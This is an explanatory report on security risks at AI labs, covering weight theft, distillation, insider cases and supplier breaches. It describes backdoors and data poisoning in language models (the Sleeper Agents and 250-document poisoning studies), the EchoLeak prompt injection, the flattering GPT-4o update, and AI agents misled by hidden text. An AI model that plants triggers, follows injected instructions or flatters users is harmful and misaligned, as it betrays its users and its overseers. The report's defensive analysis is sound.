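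As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of production weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. RAND mentions two leaks of other companies' models. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model it had given to early customers had leaked. In both cases the developer had already given outsiders a copy, so the leaks are little evidence of how hard it is to break into a lab. But they do show that nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them.

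The lack of confirmed thefts is only somewhat reassuring, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major attacks by states they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can distill another lab's model by opening accounts, asking many carefully chosen questions and training on the replies.

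Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

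The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A limit on each account would have caught little, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

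Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures. It cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict US exports of AI chips, and a company that has lost part of its lead may prefer to blame copying. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the rivals gained, since they might have reached similar results with other data.

Distillation produces a different set of weights. The copy may come close to the original on the skills its developer asked about and be much worse at others. It is less useful than stolen weights for rehearsing attacks on the provider's customers, because a weakness in the copy may not exist in the original. It probably also lacks the original's safeguards. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, but distillation involves no break-in and exposes no customer's files.

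Defenses against distillation are still immature. Anthropic hides its models' detailed reasoning behind summaries, and a smaller model also paraphrases some of the text Fable 5 writes between tool uses. When the company trained other models on the resulting transcripts, they improved less at programming and hacking than they would have without these defenses, while results in biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The company also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as distillation gets harder.

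Some of a lab's most valuable knowledge is in its techniques for building better models, rather than in the models' weights or answers. A person could pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such techniques. A theft of this kind would mainly hurt the lab, because the techniques alone don't give a thief the model that the lab's customers use.

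### Where someone could alter a model

An altered model gives customers altered answers immediately, whereas a stolen model harms them only if the thief uses it against them. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that AI laws treat malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, like theft. No malicious alteration of a leading lab's production weights has been publicly confirmed, so evidence about this danger comes from experiments and accidents.

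An attacker could change a model's behavior at several points between its training and the customer's screen.

| Point of change | What an attacker needs | How the provider can undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get text into the material the provider collects | Remove the behavior through further training, or train a new model |
| Weights | Permission to modify or replace the file | Restore a trusted copy |
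| Serving software | Access to the code that runs the model, or to a supplier's code | Return to an earlier version |
| Hidden instructions | Access to the standing text that the provider adds to requests | Edit the text |
| Routine updates | Control of any of these before a release | Withdraw the update |

Hidden instructions are probably the easiest to change, since they are ordinary text. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said that an unauthorized change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, had made it bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, but a more careful attacker would choose a change that rarely showed in the chatbot's answers.

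Altering the weights takes more skill and can be harder to spot. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited a small open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a tester who did not ask about the moon landing would have had little reason to suspect a change.

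In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. The study shows that a lab could test a sabotaged model, retrain it and still release it with the sabotage intact. Because the researchers had full control of the training, it does not show that an outsider could plant such behavior.

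A provider can guard against a swapped file by comparing the weights with a trusted fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, which changes if any number in the file changes. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all the text fragments that pass between its internal systems, which has already exposed one very rare and harmless error. None of these checks would help if the weights were altered before they were approved, because the altered model would be the trusted one.

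### How much poisoned data it takes

Attackers who cannot get into a provider may still be able to influence its training data, because models learn partly from public web pages that anyone can write. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need and reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

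Each malicious document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random text fragments. The researchers wanted to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a behavior they chose because it was harmless and easy to measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training data.

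One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Attackers may therefore not need more documents as training data grows.

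The study does not show whether this would work on a commercial model. The leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than planting a subtle behavior such as approving certain loans or weakening code. An attacker could easily publish 250 web pages but would still have to get them into a lab's training data, past filters that should catch many pages of random text. The planted behavior would also have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

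If a planted trigger did work, it would be well suited to attacking a lender. A fraudulent borrower could put the trigger phrase in the company's accounts, and the bank's agent would behave normally with every other applicant. The bank would have almost no chance of finding the trigger by testing, since it would have to guess the phrase.

Poisoned data could also reach several providers at once, because they collect text from many of the same websites. Comparing one company's model with another's would then be a poor way to detect the tampering. The other stages at which someone could alter a model usually belong to a single provider or one of its suppliers.

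### Two unintended changes

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update caused the model to flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By April 27, OpenAI recognized that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the effect. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

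OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its formal tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tends to reward agreeable answers. A gradual release would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because the trial users had approved of the change.

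The flattery was easy to notice because it affected the tone of so many conversations. The three faults that Anthropic had that summer, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), were harder to find. They came from the software and servers that ran Claude, and the model's weights were unchanged.

The first fault began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers raised that share sharply, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

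On August 25 Anthropic introduced two more faults. One, a bad server setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other was a change that exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and could make the software skip the most likely next fragment of text. Anthropic began correcting the faults in early September, but the fix for the misdirected requests did not reach all of its own service until September 16, six weeks after that fault began.

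Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms in different places, so the complaints seemed inconsistent.

A customer would have struggled to detect the first fault. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of a bank's test questions correctly, and the fault lowers this to 50% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 89.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance, the bank would have to grade about 140,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 430 of each would be enough.

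The effect also depended on how customers accessed the model. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The bad server setting affected neither cloud. Customers of all three services used the same model but depended on partly separate software.

### Updates that arrive automatically

Many organizations would receive a bad update before any of their staff had looked at it. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, 48 firms said how they handle vendors' updates to important AI systems. About a quarter, or roughly 12 firms, accept the updates automatically. Even if those 48 were a random sample, the true share among similar firms could range from about one in eight to more than one in three.

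Automatic updates carry risk, but they also deliver security fixes quickly. The risk is greatest when the same update can both fix the software and change how the model makes decisions, because the firm cannot get the fix without accepting the change.

A software developer can often reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. Dated versions of GPT-4o did not change when OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. But a dated version keeps only the model's weights constant. Customers who had chosen a particular version of Claude could still get worse answers during Anthropic's faults, because the faults were in the software that ran the model. A bank that buys a contract-review tool has even less control, since the vendor chooses the version.

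## Insiders at AI companies

An insider is an employee or contractor who has legitimate access to a provider's systems and may misuse it. Insiders can change a model's hidden instructions without hacking if their job gives them access to those instructions. How much harm they can do depends mostly on which systems they need to access for their work.

| Access | Staff who may need it | What a dishonest one could do |
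|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Researchers, engineers who run the servers | Copy the model or replace it with an altered one |
| Logs | Misuse investigators, engineers tracing faults, lawyers | Read or sell customers' prompts and files |
| Hidden instructions | Product engineers | Change how a product answers all its users |
| Deployment systems | Engineers who release updates | Send out altered software or switch off a filter |
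| Support tools | Help-desk staff, often at outside contractors | Look up account details, reset a login |

A provider can restrict access to the model weights to a fairly small group of well-paid engineers. Access for support work is harder to restrict, because a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many people to answer complaints, and the provider may hire them through a contractor that sets their pay and checks their backgrounds.

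Motives also affect which defenses work. An engineer who is leaving for a rival, or secretly working for a foreign state, wants material to take away. A support agent who accepts a bribe may have no personal use for the data. Someone under coercion, perhaps from a government that has threatened relatives, may have passed every background check and might be relieved if the company noticed. A saboteur, such as an angry employee about to lose a job, can do damage without taking anything, so checks on outgoing data don't help. Curiosity is probably the most common motive. An employee who looks up a former partner's chats harms few people, but a spy with the same access could read a government minister's chats.

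### One source instead of twenty

Suppose an intelligence service wants the confidential files of 20 banks. If each bank keeps its own files, the service needs a source at every bank. If one person in ten agrees to help, it has to approach about 200 people, and about 180 will refuse. If each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 10,000. If all 20 banks send their files to one model provider, the service needs only one source. It then has to approach about ten people, and the chance that none of the nine who refuse reports it is 63%.

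These numbers are invented, and a provider can make recruitment harder. If training raised the chance of each approach being reported to 30%, the recruiter's chance of avoiding any report would fall from 63% to 4%. The recruiter also has to find someone who can read the logs, and a well-run provider has few such people.

The threat of insiders is a weaker reason than the threat of hackers to move work to a well-defended provider. A bank that sends its loan files to a provider still has loan officers who can read them. Unless the bank also shuts down servers that its own technicians ran, the provider's staff add to the number of people who could betray it.

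### Four cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents about the machines that train and run large AI models. The documents described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The trade secrets did not include model weights or customers' data.

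Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that Ding pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. They also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, and that Google found the uploads only after he resigned.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts and in September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US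 prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for about a year at a company with one of the world's largest security teams. A careful thief with professional help would presumably have been harder to catch.

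xAI's case against one of its former engineers also concerns company secrets. In a civil suit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that the engineer had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device, deleted records to hide this, and accepted a job at OpenAI. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI there. The allegations concern xAI's technology, and xAI did not accuse the engineer of taking customers' conversations.

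In May 2025, someone changed Grok's hidden instructions without authorization. xAI said the person had bypassed its usual review, which suggests an insider, but it did not name them. No criminal charges are publicly known. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders spot a strange one, but only if the published text matches the text in use.

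On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, allegedly meant to capture conversations, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9. According to investigators cited in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI also used its own models to study the device and trace it to him.

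Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. When they asked the court to keep him in jail, they cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and Judge Alex Tse initially agreed that he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bail the court set, an offer the judge called "problematic", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying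 case*.

On November 24 the judge released him on a $1 million bond. Tse said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports.

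Whatever the court decides, a hidden microphone would get around most of the protections labs describe for their model weights. Executives may discuss an unreleased model, a customer's problem or an unpatched flaw, and a recording of the meeting would fit on a memory card.

None of the four cases involved a known theft of weights or customer logs. This is mildly reassuring, but it may partly reflect which insiders get caught. Employees who start or join rival companies attract attention, but a spy who stays in the job and reads a few logs a week may not.

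### Customers' data at Twitter and Coinbase

A case outside AI shows how staff access can harm customers directly. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, in a plot to give Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The case involved thousands of private accounts, according to Gonzales's *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia*.

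A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors charged him. Twitter's staff could look up an account's email address, phone number and recent internet addresses, which may be enough to identify an anonymous critic. Chat logs could reveal much more, because people tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their plans.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that thieves had bribed overseas support agents, who copied customers' names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The theft affected 69,461 people, less than 1% of the customers who traded in a typical month. The agents could not see passwords or move money, but the data let criminals pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. The thieves also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay.

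Coinbase estimated that the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers. That is about $2,600 to $5,800 per person affected, far above the $165 per record that Emsisoft used to estimate the cost of the MOVEit thefts. Most AI accounts hold no money, so a similar theft at a model provider would probably cost less per person. The stolen data could still help a criminal who called a bank's AI administrator, quoted the details of a real support request and asked for a new secret key.

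### What each control stops

The simplest control is to give fewer people access. If each person with access has a yearly chance *e* of betraying the company, and *k* people have access, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 18% for 2,000 people and 0.5% for 50. The principle of least access limits access to the people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. An engineer who needs a customer's logs to fix a fault can have access to that customer's logs alone, for an afternoon. This works well against employees who would look at data out of curiosity, and it makes it harder for outsiders to find an insider to recruit, but it does nothing about the 50 people who still have access.

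For those people, a company can require a second person's approval. If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt and the system picks the approver at random, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million. In practice, inattentive approvers are a bigger weakness than corrupt ones. If approvers pass three requests in ten without reading them, the control blocks only 70% of dishonest requests. The change to Grok's instructions suggests that an approval rule also does little unless the software enforces it.

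Separating duties applies the same idea to a whole process. One engineer writes a change, another approves it and a third releases it, so a saboteur needs accomplices. This is probably the best protection for hidden instructions and updates, which an insider can use to do harm without copying anything. It is hard to maintain during an overnight emergency, when one engineer may have to do all three jobs.

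Limiting the speed of outgoing data protects large files much better than small ones. At 10 megabits per second, copying the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take 18.5 days. Ding's 2,000 pages, at 100 kilobytes each, would total about 200 megabytes and take less than three minutes. Software that looks for confidential text in uploads can catch some documents, though Ding's use of a notes program shows how an employee might disguise them. The software also would not detect an insider photographing a screen.

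Tamper-evident records help investigators find out what happened. Each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone edits or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The company also has to keep a copy that the people under scrutiny cannot reach. Such records would thwart an engineer who tried to erase the traces of a theft. They deter curious employees most, because people who know that every search is permanently recorded and reviewed have more to lose. They may not deter a spy who plans to leave the country the next day.

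Vetting can uncover false work histories, large debts or a second employer, but it is weakest against people who change after they join. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before the thefts began, so no check at hiring could have found them. Later checks might have revealed his role at another company. Vetting also has to cover contractors, because they may use the same support tools as employees.

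### The insiders that labs exclude

Anthropic's security standard covers some insiders but not those in the best position to steal a model. In May 2025, days before first applying the standard to a model, the company clarified that the standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request more access. The standard therefore doesn't cover an engineer who works with the weights every day, though it does cover a salesperson who tries to get at them. Anthropic repeated the exclusion in February 2026.

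The exclusion limits only what Anthropic says it can reliably stop. These engineers are still subject to controls, and they too need a second employee's approval to access the weights. But a customer should not assume that the controls would stop a determined engineer with a foreign government's help.

Google DeepMind's standard also includes some measures against insiders. OpenAI's requirement that several people give approval would hinder a lone insider but might not stop two working together. These commitments mainly concern the model weights, so a bank worried about who can read its prompts will learn more from its contract, the data retention terms and an outside auditor's report on staff access.

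### What strict controls cost

If each of 500 researchers waits 15 minutes for approval four times a day, the lab loses 500 working hours daily, equal to the work of about 62 people. The lab can avoid much of this by letting researchers experiment on the weights through tools that prevent copying, and requiring human approval only for the few people who need more access. But some delay will remain, and a lab racing competitors has a reason to loosen controls.

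Limits on employees' access to customer data can also slow repairs, as Anthropic's privacy rules did during the faults of August and September 2025. Customers who want both fast repairs and strict privacy may have to report examples of bad answers.

Vetting can also lead to unfair treatment, especially if a company treats nationality as a sign of disloyalty. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship, with exceptions such as jobs that a government contract reserves for citizens. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had led to unfair suspicion of researchers with ties to China.

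Nationality is also a poor test. If a lab has 1,000 foreign employees and one is a spy, excluding them all removes 999 honest people. Recruiters could still approach US citizens, such as Abouammo. The lab would also lose a lot of talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

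A foreign government may find it easier to threaten employees who have family in its country. A lab can respond by giving every employee a confidential way to report pressure and promising that reporting it will not end their career. It can also base security checks on access and behavior, so that everyone who handles the model weights goes through the same checks.

### AI agents with staff access

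AI agents that write code, read logs or release updates inside a company can do many of the same things as the employees whose permissions they share. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). Instead of bribing an agent, an attacker may be able to mislead it with text hidden in a file. An agent may also do harm while pursuing a task its user gave it. Limiting access to what a job requires and keeping tamper-evident records work for agents much as they do for people. Approval by a second agent is weaker if both run on the same model, since they are likely to make the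 same mistakes, and vetting is unreliable because a model can pass its tests and behave differently later. Hidden text that misleads one agent may well mislead every copy doing the same job, whereas someone recruiting human insiders has to win them over one at a time.

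## Break-ins through providers' suppliers and connected software

An attacker who can't hack a model provider directly or recruit one of its employees may get in through another company. Providers buy software and services as any large business does. An analytics firm records how visitors use a provider's website. A data contractor hires people to grade a model's answers and may learn about unreleased models. Sales, payroll and messaging software holds customers' names, contracts and staff conversations. The provider's own programs contain open-source components, many of them maintained by volunteers or small companies. Connectors, which link a model to other software, are another possible way in.

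Each supplier usually holds far less than the provider does, but a provider has many of them. If 100 suppliers each have a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 63%. Spending more on the provider's own defenses barely changes that figure. The provider can instead limit what each supplier holds and make sure that nothing stolen from a supplier gives access to the systems that run the model.

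### How access tokens work

When a lawyer connects an AI assistant to the firm's email, the assistant sends the lawyer to the email service's own login page, so it does not receive the lawyer's password. The lawyer enters the password, passes the second login check and sees a list of the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading or sending messages. If the lawyer agrees, the email service issues an access token, a long string of characters that the assistant attaches to every later request. The email service then checks only that the token is valid and covers the request. Most large services use a standard called OAuth for this.

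The arrangement is safer than sharing a password, because the lawyer can allow the assistant to read messages but not send them, and the firm can cancel the token without disturbing anything else. But most tokens work for anyone who presents them. The email service does not repeat the second login check, because an agent working overnight would have nobody there to answer it, so a thief with a copy of the token skips the check too. Changing the lawyer's password may not help, since some services leave existing tokens valid.

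An access token often expires after about an hour, but many connectors also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens for months, or until someone cancels it. A thief who copies the refresh token can therefore keep getting access long after a stolen access token would have expired.

A provider that hosts connectors collects these tokens in one place. If 5,000 companies each connect 200 employees, it holds a million tokens. The provider can encrypt them, but its servers must use them whenever an agent runs, so an intruder who controls those servers may be able to use them too.

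An attacker can also misuse a connector without stealing anything first. In June 2025 Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

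### Salesloft Drift (August 2025)

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*. They later entered the cloud systems that ran Drift and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software.

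A Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* said that a single stolen token let the thieves reach the tokens of every organization linked to Drift. Between August 8 and 18, the thieves used a program to copy each target's data automatically. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed by September that they were affected, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number" of customers. The true number is probably in the hundreds, since most victims had no reason to announce the theft. The confirmed victims included security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk, whose expertise did not protect the tokens that Salesloft held.

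The thieves mainly wanted credentials for other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, the database company whose customers lost data in 2024. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the thieves entered its Salesforce account on August 12, spent several days studying how it was organized, and on August 17 copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 working keys to its own services in that text. Customers sometimes paste such keys into requests for help.

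The thieves could have made that final copy with an access token that lasted an hour, but they could not have spent five days preparing without a way to renew it.

The thieves did not get the files attached to Cloudflare's support cases or reach the systems that run its services. Google found that they had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of company accounts it hosted, but only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. The limits on each token therefore worked, even though the thieves had so many.

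Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, which ended the thefts there. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim three days later. It replaced the 104 keys, saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and told its customers on September 2. The investigators had at first thought only Salesforce connections were affected, but on August 28 they advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had still not explained in September how the thieves got into its GitHub account.

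A model provider that hosts connectors would be in Salesloft's position, but its tokens might give access to email, file storage and code as well as sales records.

### Mixpanel (November 2025)

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their API accounts. Mixpanel said it detected a campaign of deceptive text messages on November 8, 2025. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported data that included records about OpenAI's API customers. The break-in also affected other companies that used Mixpanel, but it did not spread into OpenAI's own systems.

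The OpenAI records contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and account or organization numbers. OpenAI said the attacker had obtained no prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. Zero data retention would not have protected customers, because it does not cover account details.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing. It received a copy of the affected data on November 25, more than two weeks after Mixpanel noticed the attack, and criminals could have used the data in the meantime. The people named in it were unusually good targets because many of them manage their employer's API keys. A message that quoted the right organization number and asked the recipient to "renew" a key would look convincing.

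### LiteLLM, Mercor and Claude Mythos (spring 2026)

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company's software send requests to many providers' models in the same format. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published tampered versions of it on the public index that programmers install Python software from. These versions searched the computers that installed them for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The index's operators removed the tampered versions within hours, but many companies' systems install updates automatically.

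Mercor, a contractor that recruits people to produce and grade training data for AI labs, was one of the companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ used the LiteLLM compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The data included candidates' profiles and personal information. Mercor also handles material from AI companies, and Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach.

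In April, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organizations. According to Tom's Hardware, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, two things helped the group get in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of the company's services. The group also guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models, which it reportedly knew from the Mercor data.

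The press has told this as a single chain of break-ins, but the evidence for its links varies a great deal.

| Reported link | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delve, a compliance company, gave LiteLLM false security credentials, which led to the compromise | Press allegation | Weak |
| The tampered LiteLLM let attackers into Mercor | Mercor said the compromise had affected it | Confirmed by the victim, though not in detail |
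| Mercor's data revealed how Anthropic names its models | Press reports | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| The group used Mythos through a contractor's access | Press reports, and Anthropic's statement that it was investigating | Partly confirmed |

A false certificate could have hidden poor security from LiteLLM's users, but it would not have given attackers access. The third link matters less than it seems to, because knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the intrusion had needed only a contractor, an address pattern and a guess. The contractor's access was the essential part, because the group might have found the pattern elsewhere or by trial and error.

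Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to News Anarchist (2026). Anthropic had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The group with access reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid attention. Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

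One security specialist told Fortune (2026) that if an online forum could gain access to Mythos, China had already done so. That is a guess, but the restricted launch included 12 partners and more than 40 other organizations, each with employees and contractors, so an intelligence service would have had many people to approach.

### Cathedral (October 2026)

Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defenses through the company's bug-bounty program, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents found a way into internal systems in that time through other companies' sales, human resources and IT software. Cathedral has not named the vendors or the flaws, and its report was still a draft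 in late October.

The 12 hours may not cover all of the work. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, Cathedral failed against the provider's own defenses, then quickly succeeded against its suppliers' products with the same team and tools.

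The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages about advanced models on Slack, a workplace chat service. They also reached business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

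Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials, disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about the test. Cathedral wrote that the test revealed a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the program's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good security research practice.

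Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that applications connected to a company's systems are a difficult risk for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

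On the facts both sides accept, Cathedral showed that outsiders could read some of a leading lab's internal discussions, but not that they could steal a model or a bank's loan files. Internal discussions can still be valuable, because staff may mention unreleased capabilities, unpatched flaws or the names of people with access to the weights. An Anthropic employee who resigned in September had already criticized the company for relying on conventional business software to handle dangerous technology.

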